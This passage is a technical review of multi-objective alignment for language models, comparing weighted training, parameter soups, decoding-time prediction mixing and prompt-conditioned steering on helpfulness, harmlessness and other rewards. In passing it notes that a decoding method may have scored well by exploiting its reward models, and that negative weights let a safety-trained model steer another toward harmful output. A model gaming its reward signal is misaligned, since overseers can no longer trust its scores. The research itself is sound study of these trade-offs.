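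Part of the failure came from how the models generated text. The UltraFeedback models produced long, repetitive answers, in some cases averaging about 970 words. Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with settings that discourage repetition. For honesty and instruction-following, mean scores on both objectives were then above the starting model's at every weighting, bringing the correct predictions to four out of five. Truthfulness still fell. The same reward model scored both versions, so it isn't clear whether the new answers were better or scored higher only because they were less repetitive.

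The outcome also depended on the training data. Dropping examples longer than 512 tokens, which removed about two thirds of the HelpSteer pairs, lowered both correctness and helpfulness below the starting model's scores at helpfulness weights of 0.6 and above. In another test, training the reward model for the margin only on pairs where instruction-following and helpfulness disagreed moved the results toward a trade-off without fully producing one, so the conflict rate alone doesn't determine the outcome. Every result comes from a single training run on a 7-billion-parameter model.

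Tsoi and Dönmez don't estimate how many runs their predictions would save, but the earlier counts allow a rough estimate. Covering HelpSteer's five qualities with weights in steps of 0.1 would take 1,001 runs. If helpfulness, correctness and coherence can share one weight, three objectives remain and the count falls to 66. This assumes the three qualities still improve together when all three are trained jointly, but the experiments only covered pairs. For helpfulness and correctness alone, one run could replace eleven, because the model with a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness scored highest on both.

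A developer who wrongly predicts that objectives will conflict wastes compute by training several models when one would be enough. If the developer instead trains a single model because they wrongly predict that the objectives are compatible, every user gets the same balance between them.

### What the expense buys

A separate training run optimises a model directly for one weighting, without the compromises of a mixed or conditioned model. The developer can also test each model on its own before release, but Kim and colleagues point out that human review and red-teaming of every candidate add to the cost.

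Training a model directly for a weighting still doesn't guarantee the best model for that weighting. Tsoi and Dönmez trained MODPO models for helpfulness and harmlessness at eleven weightings from 0 to 1, using plain DPO for the one with no weight on helpfulness. The model trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness scored 3.54 for helpfulness and 10.58 for harm. The model trained at 0.6 scored 4.47 and 9.86, so it was both more helpful and less harmful, and would have been the better choice even for someone who asked for 0.7. Similarly, the model trained at 0.8 beat the one trained at 0.9, and the model trained at 0.2 beat the one trained at 0.1, on both measures. Random variation between runs could explain this, as could differences between the training data and the reward models that scored the answers.

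Tsoi and Dönmez found a mean difference of 1.06 in helpfulness score between a model trained at the requested weighting and the nearest of six trained models. With only three trained models, the difference was 2.01. These are absolute differences, which treat direct training as the ideal, so a higher score from the nearby model counts as an error just as a lower one does.

Training a separate model for each weighting also leaves the problems of the weighted sum unsolved. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists sensitivity to the scale of each reward, reward models whose scores don't mean the same thing, and gradient interference, in which the update for one objective partly cancels the update for another.

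Users may not know which weighting they want, either. Kim and colleagues note that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may find that a model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 doesn't behave as they intended. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* and replace the weights with thresholds. The developer picks a primary objective to maximise and sets a minimum level for each of the others. It may be easier to specify "as helpful as possible, provided it is at least this harmless" than a ratio.

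### Can a weighted sum reach every trade-off?

Some researchers argue that fixed weights miss part of the Pareto front no matter how many models the developer trains. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard geometric argument. If the front has a dent, any weighted sum is higher at one edge of the dent or the other than at a point inside it. This is also why no weighting selects reply E in the hunting example.

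The argument is valid, but it only matters if the front has a dent. Language models sample their responses at random, which fills in dents, as the mixture of refusals and lists did for reply E. A developer can mix any two policies in different proportions to reach every point on the straight line between their mean scores, so the set of achievable mean scores is convex.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, cite an earlier proof that linear scalarisation can find all Pareto-optimal policies if it can choose among all stochastic policies. They also show by example that it can fail when policies must be deterministic, meaning that they choose one fixed action in each situation. Consistent with this, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that, in the decision processes it studies, the front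 lies on the surface of a convex shape whose corners are deterministic policies, and mixtures of those policies give the points in between.

The KL penalty is a convex function of the response probabilities, so subtracting it keeps the problem concave and creates no dents in the trade-off curve. The thresholds of Agnihotri and colleagues rely on the same structure. The solution is a weighted sum, with weights the algorithm finds to meet the minimum levels. Thresholds therefore give the developer another way to specify a trade-off, but in this setting weights with a suitable KL strength can reach the same trade-offs.

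A real model can't represent every stochastic policy, though. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates two steps. The first calculates the ideal response probabilities for a given weighting, using a formula like the one for π* above. The second fits a network to those probabilities as closely as the network's limits allow. A small adapter might be able to learn the plain list or the refusal but be unable to produce each of them half the time. Averaging the parameters of two networks wouldn't supply the missing mixture either, because it doesn't generally average their response probabilities. The scores that such a model can reach may then have dents, and the geometric argument applies again.

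Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, is an extreme case because the model gives one fixed response to each prompt. Even so, scores averaged over hundreds of prompts may barely show a dent, since the model can refuse some prompts and answer others.

Lu and colleagues base their concern on the non-linear, non-convex relationship between a network's parameters and its scores. That relationship can make training get stuck in a poor solution, but it doesn't show that the set of reachable scores is non-convex. A better optimiser with the same weighting would help if training were stuck, but not if the set of reachable scores were non-convex.

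Their experiments don't separate these explanations. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems to give correct, short and clear answers, and changed the weights during training instead of fixing them. One version raises an objective's weight when its gradient is large and points in the same direction as the other objectives' gradients. With the GRPO algorithm, this version averaged 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens per answer. The most accurate of three fixed weightings matched that accuracy but used 831 tokens. But the weight on brevity quickly settled near 0.2, and none of the three fixed weightings put it below 0.25. A fixed weighting closer to the final one might have done equally well.

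The other version multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, depending on whether the latest update extended the front. The factor is the same for all objectives, so it doesn't change the balance between them. The usual form of GRPO also standardises rewards within each group of responses, which would cancel the factor.

Dynamic weighting helped less when the objectives conflicted. On Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter answers were less accurate, Lu and colleagues report only limited gains. Each run also produces a model with one fixed balance of objectives, so users who want different balances still need separate runs.

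Even when a weighted sum can reach the whole front, it may give poor control over where on the front a model ends up. In the hunting example without a KL penalty, the model jumps from refusing to giving the list with advice at a helpfulness weight of 0.25, and no weighting picks out a particular mixture of the two. Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which multiplies each objective's shortfall from its best possible score by that objective's weight, then minimises the largest result. With weights of 0.15 on helpfulness and 0.85 on harmlessness, the model would give the list with advice about 46% of the time and refuse otherwise. A model limited to one fixed reply would give the pointer to the wildlife agency, a reply that no weighted sum selects. Tchebycheff scalarisation gives smoother control over the trade-off, but a developer who fixes the weights before training still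 needs a run for each weighting.

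## Can a few separately trained models be combined afterwards?

Combining models after training replaces most of these training runs with a calculation. A developer with three objectives trains three models, one for each, instead of the 66 needed to cover every weighting in steps of 0.1. For a given weighting, the developer either averages the models' parameters into one model or runs all three and combines their predictions for each next word.

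### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed the simplest rule. The developer makes one copy of an instruction-tuned model for each objective, trains each copy with ordinary RLHF on that objective's reward, and averages the copies parameter by parameter:

θ(w) = w₁·θ₁ + w₂·θ₂ + … + w_K·θ_K

In the hunter's model, each parameter is 0.9 times its value in the helpful model plus 0.1 times its value in the harmless one. The result is a single network of the original size, so it generates text at the usual speed. The developer can also try several sets of coefficients on validation prompts and keep the one with the highest weighted score.

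Averaging two good networks can produce a useless one, so it isn't obvious that this should work. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. An attention layer computes how much words matter to each other by multiplying the outputs of two matrices, the queries and the keys. If we flip the sign of both matrices in one copy of a model, the minus signs cancel and the copy behaves exactly as before. But if we average that copy equally with the original, both matrices become zero, and the layer gives every word the same weight.

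Averaging relies on linear mode connectivity: when models are fine-tuned from the same starting point, performance tends to stay high along the straight line between their parameters. Rame and colleagues extend this to several rewards by assuming that the averaged model scores at least as well on each objective as the weighted average of the separate models' scores. This assumption is modest, since picking one of the models at random for each prompt would already satisfy it. They also make the stronger assumption that the averaged models cover the whole Pareto front that the same training procedure could reach.

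They call the two assumptions working hypotheses and prove that both hold approximately when each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters and all the rewards curve along the same axes. These conditions are a reasonable approximation if fine-tuning barely moves the parameters, which also explains why the copies need a shared pretrained start. Connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch.

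The main language experiments used the 2023 model LLaMA-7B, with PPO and low-rank adapters. For news summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other factuality. The averaged models scored above the straight line between the two single-objective models, and their front passed through the point for a model trained on both rewards equally. Rame and colleagues compared fronts by the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news, this area was 0.367 for the averaged models and 0.340 for a set of separately trained MORLHF models. On Reddit posts, the averaged models did slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186. Each front of averaged models required two training runs.

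Results outside text generation were similar. The two approaches tied on image captioning, the soup had the better front on image generation, and a model trained on the even mixture was slightly better at simulated walking. In the captioning test, using the requested weights as the coefficients was close to optimal, and both rewards changed steadily as the coefficients changed. This is good evidence of steerability, but only for two measures of word overlap with a reference caption. In the question-answering and assistant tasks, the reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate, so none of these tests involved as sharp a conflict as the one between helpfulness and harmlessness.

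### Merging opposed preferences

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested more direct conflicts. They defined three pairs of opposed preferences: answers written for a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. They trained a separate policy for each of the six preferences, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Tulu model and using GPT-4 in place of human raters. For a user with one preference from each pair, they merged the three matching policies. They compared this mainly with a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the preferences written in its prompt.

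GPT-4 and human judges disagreed about which approach was better. In direct comparisons, the merged models won 53% of the decided cases when GPT-4 judged, but only 44% when 24 crowdworkers did. Both approaches beat the untrained model and ordinary RLHF with either kind of judge. The test had only 50 prompts, which Jang and colleagues had also used to choose which checkpoint of each policy to keep.

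Merging has a clearer advantage when preferences are added later. Jang and colleagues added "sassy" and "sarcastic" to the style dimension, making 16 combinations. For the soup, they trained two new policies and kept the old ones. They had to retrain the prompted model on all 16 combinations, and GPT-4 then judged it the loser to the soup in 59% of the decided comparisons.

They describe the amount of training as growing linearly with the number of preferences for the soup and exponentially for the prompted model. With ten dimensions, the soup would need 20 policies, while there would be 1,024 combinations of preferences. But the prompted model still needs only one training run, and it may not have to see every combination. With three dimensions, the soup took six runs and the prompted model took one. The experiment only switched preferences on and off, so it doesn't show whether a user could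 get a slightly friendlier answer.

### Where averages fall short

Wang and colleagues tested a soup on three summarisation rewards at 13 weightings. The soup did best when all the weight was on one objective, where it is the same as the single-objective model. At the weightings in between, a model whose mixed parameters had been trained together consistently beat the soup.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show how this can happen with a model that has only two parameters, x and y. The two rewards are

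r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best model for r₁ is at (1, 1) and the best for r₂ is at (3, −1). Their average is (2, 0), but the best model when the two rewards are weighted equally is at (2, −0.6). Averaging gives both models' values of y equal weight, but r₂ penalises errors in y four times as heavily as r₁ does, so the best compromise on y is closer to the second model's value.

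The weighted reward is −3.5 at the average and −2.6 at the true optimum, a shortfall of 0.9. The best point on the straight line between the two models, about 29% of the first and 71% of the second, reduces the shortfall to 0.26. If both rewards had the same curvature in every direction, the plain average would have been the true optimum.

Bone Soup trains models on mixed rewards before merging them. Each model, called a backbone, gives most of the weight to one objective and splits the rest equally among the others. With three objectives and a main weight of 0.6, the backbones train on weights of 0.6/0.2/0.2, 0.2/0.6/0.2 and 0.2/0.2/0.6. The developer uses short trial runs to find a suitable main weight between 0.5 and 1, then trains one backbone per objective. In the two-parameter example, backbones trained at 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 average to about (2, −0.58), whose reward is within 0.001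 of the best possible.

Because each backbone was trained on a mix of objectives, the developer has to find mixing coefficients that combine the backbones' training weights into the requested weights, instead of using the requested weights directly. For even weights, the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5. For all the weight on the first objective, they are 3 and −2, because 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1 and 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. The mixture then extrapolates beyond both backbones, to about (1, 0.06) in the example, where r₁ is −0.87, compared with 0 for a model trained on r₁ alone. Bone Soup therefore improves the middle of the front but can lose quality at the ends, where an ordinary soup performs best.

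Xie and colleagues report that in their experiments, Bone Soup controlled generation better than earlier methods and came closer to the Pareto front. If the main weight is too low, the backbones end up very similar, which they say makes the merged models harder to control.

### Routing among adapters

Hierarchical experts (HoE) instead adds models in the middle and learns how to combine them. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, build it as follows:

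1. Take a model already trained for each objective, subtract the starting model's parameters, and compress each difference into a low-rank adapter.
2. Merge the differences for weightings such as 0.5/0.5, using rules that strengthen changes useful to all objectives and suppress conflicting ones, and compress the results into further adapters.
3. Train small routers with the adapters frozen. At each layer, a router reads the model's internal state and decides how much to use each adapter for the current input.
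4. For a new weighting, find the nearest weightings that have an adapter or a router, and blend these in proportion.

Suppose there are experts at 1/0, 0.5/0.5 and 0/1, and a user asks for 0.7/0.3. HoE blends 40% of the first expert with 60% of the second, which gives the requested weighting. Without the routers and merged adapters, HoE would be an ordinary soup, because adding up the adapters' outputs with weights that sum to 1 gives the same result as averaging the adapted layers. HoE differs from a soup because its routers can use more of the harmless adapter for a question about poisons than for one about pasta.

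Li and colleagues compared HoE with 15 other methods on 14 objectives and 200 weightings. In the two-objective tests, HoE's Pareto front was better than those of Rewarded Soups and prediction mixing at every weighting and came close to that of separately trained MORLHF models. HoE still outperformed Rewarded Soups and prediction mixing when it used adapters without routers.

HoE requires single-objective models to be trained first, and its routers need their own reinforcement learning. The HoE paper nevertheless describes the method as needing no model training and lists zero trained models in its cost comparison. Karouzos and Aletras, who adapted HoE for their own comparison, count three training stages.

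Their results are a more recent test of post-hoc methods, on Qwen and Olmo models. Their method, which trains the adapters together, had a higher hypervolume than every merging method on all four models, both for helpfulness and harmlessness and for maths with formatting instructions. On the two larger Qwen models, for every setting of every merging method, at least one setting of their method scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness. HoE did better than simple merging in some cases. It had the highest helpfulness score of any baseline on Qwen3.5-9B, and on Olmo 3 7B its hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness was higher than that of the jointly trained adapters.

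### Mixing predictions

Averaging parameters is a heuristic, but there is an exact rule for combining predictions. It follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose a developer trains one model per objective from the same starting model π_ref, with the same penalty strength β. If training succeeds completely, the model for objective i is

π_i(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_i(x, y)/β) / Z_i(x)

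Now raise each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results:

π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ · … = π_ref^(w₁ + w₂ + …) · exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)/β) / (Z₁^w₁ · Z₂^w₂ · …)

The weights sum to 1, so π_ref appears once, and the Z terms don't depend on the response. The right-hand side is therefore proportional to π_ref · exp(w·r/β), the best policy for the weighting w. The left-hand side is a weighted geometric mean of the single-objective models' probabilities. Rescaling it to sum to 1 gives exactly the model that is the target of a separate training run at that weighting.

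We can check this on the hunting question, using the earlier starting probabilities and scores, β = 1 and only replies A, B and C. The model trained for helpfulness gives B, the list with advice, 6% of the time, and the model trained for harmlessness gives it 29% of the time. Choosing between the two models by a coin flip would give B about 17% of the time, but their geometric mean gives it 56% of the time, the same as training directly at even weights. The geometric mean favours replies that neither model rules out, so B gains on the refusal, which the helpful model almost never gives, and on the plain list, which the harmless model rarely gives.

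The rule holds only if the models were trained from the same starting model with the same β. If the helpful model was trained with β = 0.1 and the harmless model with β = 0.2, mixing them evenly gives the best policy for weights of two thirds on helpfulness and one third on harmlessness.

Shi and colleagues turned the rule into multi-objective decoding (MOD). Listing every possible response and rescaling the probabilities is impossible, so MOD applies the rule one token at a time. It runs all the models on the text so far, combines their probabilities for the next token, and picks the token with the highest result. This amounts to taking a weighted average of the models' logits, the scores a network produces before converting them to probabilities. MOD only approximates the exact rule, because two models can assign similar probabilities to the next token but very different ones to the text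 that follows. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce quality. MOD also has to run every model for every token.

Parameter averaging can be seen as an approximation to prediction mixing that needs less computation. The two are identical if the models differ only in their final linear layer, and Rame and colleagues argue that they are close whenever fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly. In their captioning test, combining predictions worked better than averaging parameters but took twice as much computation at inference. Shi and colleagues prove that in some cases no average of the parameters gives the best policy, even with a KL penalty.

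### How well prediction mixing works

Shi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with PPO and compared the methods' fronts over a range of weightings. On Reddit summaries, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness, MOD's front was generally above those of Rewarded Soups and MORLHF. On an assistant task with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD beat Rewarded Soups on every pair of rewards, and its overall reward was 12.8% higher than theirs when all three were weighted equally. MOD was worse than MORLHF at balancing harmlessness and humour. In a safety test with models trained by DPO, MOD was generally better than Rewarded Soups and slightly worse than MODPO.

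MOD scored better than direct training on the summaries, but it may have done so by exploiting the reward models. One way to check is to measure how far the policy has moved from its starting model, but MOD picks tokens greedily and doesn't define a policy to measure. Shi and colleagues give sample outputs instead.

They also mixed three larger models: a 7-billion-parameter model for code and two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained on safety comparisons and one on general quality. The table lists the weights in that order. Higher scores are better, except for toxicity.

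| Model or weighting | Coding | Maths | Reasoning | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| Quality model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.57 / 0.10 / 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 / 0.10 / 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.58 |

The coding score rose steadily with the weight on the code model, so the weights controlled the result. The last mixture beat the code model on all four measures. But the even mixture was worse at coding than any of its three ingredients, including the two with no special training in code. The derivation doesn't rule this out, because models of different sizes can't have the same starting point.

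The weights can also be negative. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the safety-trained models became much more harmful, and the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 with helpfulness alone to −14.9. A soup with the same weights only repeated one word. The drop in harmlessness shows impressive control, but it also means that a model trained to be harmless can be used to steer another model toward harm.

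### A compromise that neither model gives

Wang and colleagues use a small example with three possible responses to show where mixing fails. The first response scores 1 on one objective and 0 on the other, the second scores 0 and 1, and the third is a compromise that scores 0.75 on both. When the two objectives are weighted equally, the compromise is best, with a score of 0.75 against 0.5 for each of the others.

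With no KL penalty, the model trained on the first objective always gives the first response, and the model trained on the second always gives the second. Neither ever gives the compromise, so the geometric mean of its two probabilities is zero. The geometric mean is also zero for the other two responses, because each has probability zero under one of the models. The mixture is therefore undefined.

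A better mixing rule wouldn't help. Shi and colleagues describe a set of four responses in which either the third or the fourth is a good compromise and the other is worthless. Single-objective models trained without a penalty are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on these models can identify the good compromise. The same is true of averaging their parameters.

A KL penalty solves the problem in principle, because each model's probabilities then reflect how well each response scores on that model's objective. The table shows the results of combining the models with equal weights if all three responses start out equally likely. In the last column, we assume a small training error that adds one in a million to the probability each single-objective model gives the response that scores lowest on its objective.

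| β | Compromise in each single-objective model | Compromise in the exact mixture | Compromise in the mixture with a small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.6% | 86% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 0.67% | 98.7% | 77% |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 10¹¹ | almost 100% | under 1 in 100 million |

At β = 0.1, each model gives the compromise often enough for the mixture to recover it, and a small training error hardly matters. At β = 0.01, the exact mixture still gives the compromise, but only because the compromise's probability of 10⁻¹¹ is larger than the geometric mean for each of the two extreme responses, about 10⁻²². The training error raises that mean to 10⁻³, and the mixture then almost always gives one of the extreme responses.

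Training is unlikely to remove such an error, because the error lowers a single-objective model's score, including the penalty, by less than a millionth of a point, though it lowers the mixture's score by about a quarter of a point. A model that gives the compromise once in 70 billion responses will also almost never produce it during reinforcement learning, so training doesn't directly correct the probability of that response.

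The effect of β depends on its size relative to the differences in reward. The compromise scores 0.25 less than each model's top-scoring response, so each model gives it exp(−0.25/β) times the probability of that response. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would have the same effect as dividing β by ten.

Wang and colleagues also prove a general bound: if each single-objective model is within ε of its own best score, the mixture's shortfall is at most ε times a factor, up to a constant. The factor grows with how much the two models differ, measured by the largest ratio between the probabilities they give the same response. It also grows with the inverse square of the smallest probability that either model gives to any response that matters. If one model gives zero probability to a response that the other can produce, the factor is infinite.

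This bound explains what can go wrong, but it is too loose to give a useful guarantee for a real model. In the example at β = 0.1, where mixing works well, the smallest probability is about 0.00004, and its inverse square alone makes the factor more than 500 million. Any particular hundred-word reply usually has a far smaller probability. A similar bound from Shi and colleagues depends on the largest error in the logarithm of a probability. That measure is more informative here because the one-in-a-million error at β = 0.01 is tiny as a probability but multiplies the correct value by about 10³⁷.

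Training on mixed rewards avoids the problem in this example. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the compromise scores 0.75 and the best alternative 0.6, so both of Bone Soup's backbones would learn to give the compromise, even without a KL penalty. But without the penalty the backbones would be the same model, and no mixture of them could serve someone who cared about only one objective. The ordinary soup serves those users well but misses the compromise.

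Combining models afterwards is therefore reasonably safe when they share a starting model and a penalty strength, and when each still gives good compromises a noticeable share of the time. Averaging parameters also requires that fine-tuning hasn't moved the models far from their shared start. A developer can check for good compromises by sampling a few hundred replies from each single-objective model and looking for answers that a user with even weights would want. If none appear, the developer should train at least one model at an intermediate weighting and compare the mixture with it.

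## How well does a model steer when the preference is written in its prompt?

A developer can write the preference into the prompt and vary it across training examples, which trains one model directly on the intermediate weightings instead of mixing finished models. Switching from serving the hunter to serving the teacher then only requires changing a few words of the prompt. The developer stores one model, and generating a reply takes about as much compute as with an ordinary model. Gupta and colleagues, who developed one of these methods, note that earlier ones took little compute to train and run but steered less well than the alternatives.

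The numbers in the prompt mean different things in different methods. Some prompts give a target score, such as 7 for helpfulness, that the response should match. Others give a weight for each score, and the model should produce the response with the highest weighted total. The earliest methods mainly trained the model to imitate responses that already had scores, while later ones train it on scores given to its own responses.

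### Imitating scored responses

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, used score targets. Their prompt lists seven attributes with whole-number scores from 0 to 9, for example quality 6, toxicity 0 and humour 9. Training has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict a response's attribute scores, using conversations that people rated for the Open Assistant dataset.
2. Use this predictor to score the responses in several datasets, including about 349,000 conversations that had no such ratings.
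3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model to reproduce each response, given the user's message and the response's scores.
4. Ask the fine-tuned model for responses of quality 9, score what it actually wrote, and fine-tune it again on those responses with their measured scores.

Bad responses are useful in this scheme because their low scores mark them as bad. The developer keeps them in the training data and asks for high scores when the model is in use. In step 4, if the target quality is 9 but the predictor scores the response at 6, that response becomes an example of quality 6.

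The main experiment tested response quality, not steering. Dong and colleagues fixed quality and helpfulness at 9 and every other attribute at 0, and ran a 43-billion-parameter model on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark. Rankings by 12 volunteers implied a 59% chance of beating ChatGPT 3.5, though the two models' uncertainty ranges overlapped. With GPT-4 as the judge, adding human-rated attribute scores to the training prompts raised the model's total score from 80% to 96% of ChatGPT 3.5's, by far the largest gain from any part of the method.

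The steering tests were much smaller. Dong and colleagues took 100 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies, and scored the model's answers with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. As the toxicity setting went from 0 to 3, 6 and 9, the average score rose from 0.063 to 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. That is a rise of only 0.04 across the whole range, and more than half of it came between settings 0 and 3. They tested humour on two prompts. When the model was asked for a joke, the humour setting acted more like a switch than a gradual control. The model told a joke at 9 and claimed not to know any at 6 or below.

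One reason for weak control is that step 3 never checks whether a new response has the requested scores. It only makes the recorded responses more probable. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out this gap and uses a revised method, SteerLM 2.0, to close it. By Bayes' rule, the ideal conditioned model satisfies

P(y|a, x) ∝ P(a|x, y) · P(y|x)

where a is the list of requested scores. The first factor on the right is the chance that response y really has those scores, which a reward model can estimate. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses from the original SteerLM model and trains the new one toward these ideal probabilities, so a fluent response that misses the requested scores loses probability.

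Training by imitation can also move a model far from its starting point. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a re-implementation of SteerLM produced text with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it low probability, while the model trained with DPO stayed close to the starting model. The re-implementation differed from the original SteerLM in several ways, so the original may not have moved as far.

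### From a weighting to a score target

Another drawback of score targets is that users must know which combinations of scores are possible. Suppose someone asks the hunting question and requests 4 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness. A model that follows this request exactly gives reply D, "it depends where you live", even though reply B, the list with legal advice, scores higher on both. If the user requests 9 for both, none of the five replies scores high enough.

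Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, build this conversion into the method. The prompt for their model, RiC, also contains reward values, but the user supplies a weighting and a formula converts it into target rewards. They derived the formula from a simplified convex version of the problem, aiming to choose targets near the Pareto front. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on responses labelled with their rewards. In later rounds the model writes new responses, reward models score them, and fine-tuning continues on the ones that pass a filter. Yang and colleagues report that RiC accommodated different rewards in language and image models, using about 10% of the GPU hours of multi-objective reinforcement learning. The formula still depends on each reward's range, as Lee and colleagues note, so the developer has to know roughly how high and low the scores can go.

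Directional preference alignment, which Wang, Lin and colleagues also introduced in 2024, replaces the score targets in the prompt with a direction, meaning the proportions in which the model should pursue the rewards. Its training is similar to RiC's, with repeated rounds of sampling, filtering by reward models, and fine-tuning. Controllable preference optimisation, which Guo, Cui and colleagues proposed in the same year, puts a target score in the prompt for each objective the user wants to control, for example 5 for helpfulness, and trains the model with a loss similar to DPO's. Gupta and colleagues consider its data requirements a serious obstacle, because every training response needs a label for every objective, while developers usually have one dataset for helpfulness and a separate one for harmlessness.

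### What imitation doesn't teach

Suppose the training data for questions like the hunter's contain only plain lists, which score (9, 3), and refusals, which score (1, 9). A user then asks for (7, 7). The model might write a list with legal advice, give a plain list half the time and a refusal the other half, or write a vague reply that is neither helpful nor safe. All three are consistent with the training data. Supervised fine-tuning never scores the model's attempt at (7, 7), so it provides no feedback on which one was right.

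More data would fill some of these gaps, but existing datasets are least likely to contain the combinations people most want, those with high scores on several conflicting objectives. Having the model generate extra examples helps only if it already sometimes produces the missing kind of reply. In SteerLM's fourth step, Dong and colleagues requested only combinations of scores that occurred in their annotated data, so the step could refine those combinations but didn't deliberately explore others. And if a filter keeps only the best responses, the model isn't trained on the discarded ones, so fine-tuning never directly makes them less probable.

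### Learning from the model's own responses

Reinforcement learning provides that feedback. Jang and colleagues compared their personalised soups with an early example, a prompted model that later papers call P-MORL. The prompted model's reward during training depended on which preferences the prompt specified.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO on fresh responses. One training step of their method, multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), goes as follows:

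1. Draw a weighting at random, rounded to one decimal place.
2. Write each objective's name and weight in front of the user's message.
3. Sample two responses from the current model.
4. Score both on every objective. The reward models see only the user's message, without the weights.
5. Add up each response's scores using the weights, and mark the response with the higher total as preferred.
6. Update the model with the DPO loss on this pair.

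Suppose the first response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.95. The preferred response depends on the weighting:

| Weights (helpfulness / harmlessness) | First response | Second response | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.59 | First |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.68 | Second |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.86 | Second |

The label flips when the weight on helpfulness falls below about 0.62. Training therefore favours the first response in some steps and the second in others, and the model can fit both labels only by using the weights in its prompt. The model actually samples a new pair each time, but similar pairs come up under different weightings, which has the same effect.

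This also removes the need for responses labeled on every objective, because separate reward models score whatever the policy writes. The drawback is that a label records which response won but not by how much. The second response wins by 0.02 at weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and by 0.44 at weights of 0.2 and 0.8, but the DPO loss is the same if the model gives the two responses the same relative odds in both cases.

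### A wider front or better compromises

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two tasks with conflicting rewards. One was to answer prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The other was to summarise Reddit posts. For the summaries, one reward measured overall quality and favoured fuller summaries, while the other measured whether the post supported the summary and favoured shorter ones. They used PaLM 2 models in two sizes, with the smaller used only as a policy, and tested each method at eleven weightings from 0 to 1.

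They also tried to give every method a similar amount of compute. MO-ODPO and P-MORL each went through the training prompts twice. The soups needed one model per objective, so each of those models went through the prompts once. RiC had six rounds of supervised fine-tuning on existing data and four more on its own samples. The P-MORL in this comparison received the same numerical weights as MO-ODPO.

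Comparing four of these methods separates the effect of the training algorithm from the effect of steering by soup or by prompt. Rewarded Soups and P-MORL use reinforcement learning, while MO-ODPO and a new baseline, online DPO soups, use online DPO. Each pair contains one soup and one prompted model.

MO-ODPO achieved a better Pareto front than P-MORL, Rewarded Soups and RiC on both tasks and at both model sizes. Its results were also evenly spaced, while P-MORL was less steerable. Since MO-ODPO and P-MORL used the same prompts, the improvement over P-MORL came from the training algorithm. Changing how a prompted model is trained may therefore improve poor steering more than changing its prompt.

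MO-ODPO didn't dominate the online DPO soups. The soups had the highest score on each single objective and a very wide, steerable front, but their compromises between the two objectives were worse. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to each model in a soup doing poorly on the reward it wasn't trained on. The weak KL penalty they used (a coefficient of 0.01, with rewards scaled roughly from 0 to 1) may have made this worse. In the earlier example with three responses, fully trained single-objective models almost never gave the compromise response at that setting.

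At equal compute, the prompted model had less range at the extremes than the soup but better quality in the middle. It therefore suits a developer whose users mostly want some of each objective, while the soup would be better for one whose users mostly want a single objective. The fronts are plotted without a table of scores, so it is hard to say how much range the prompted model lost.

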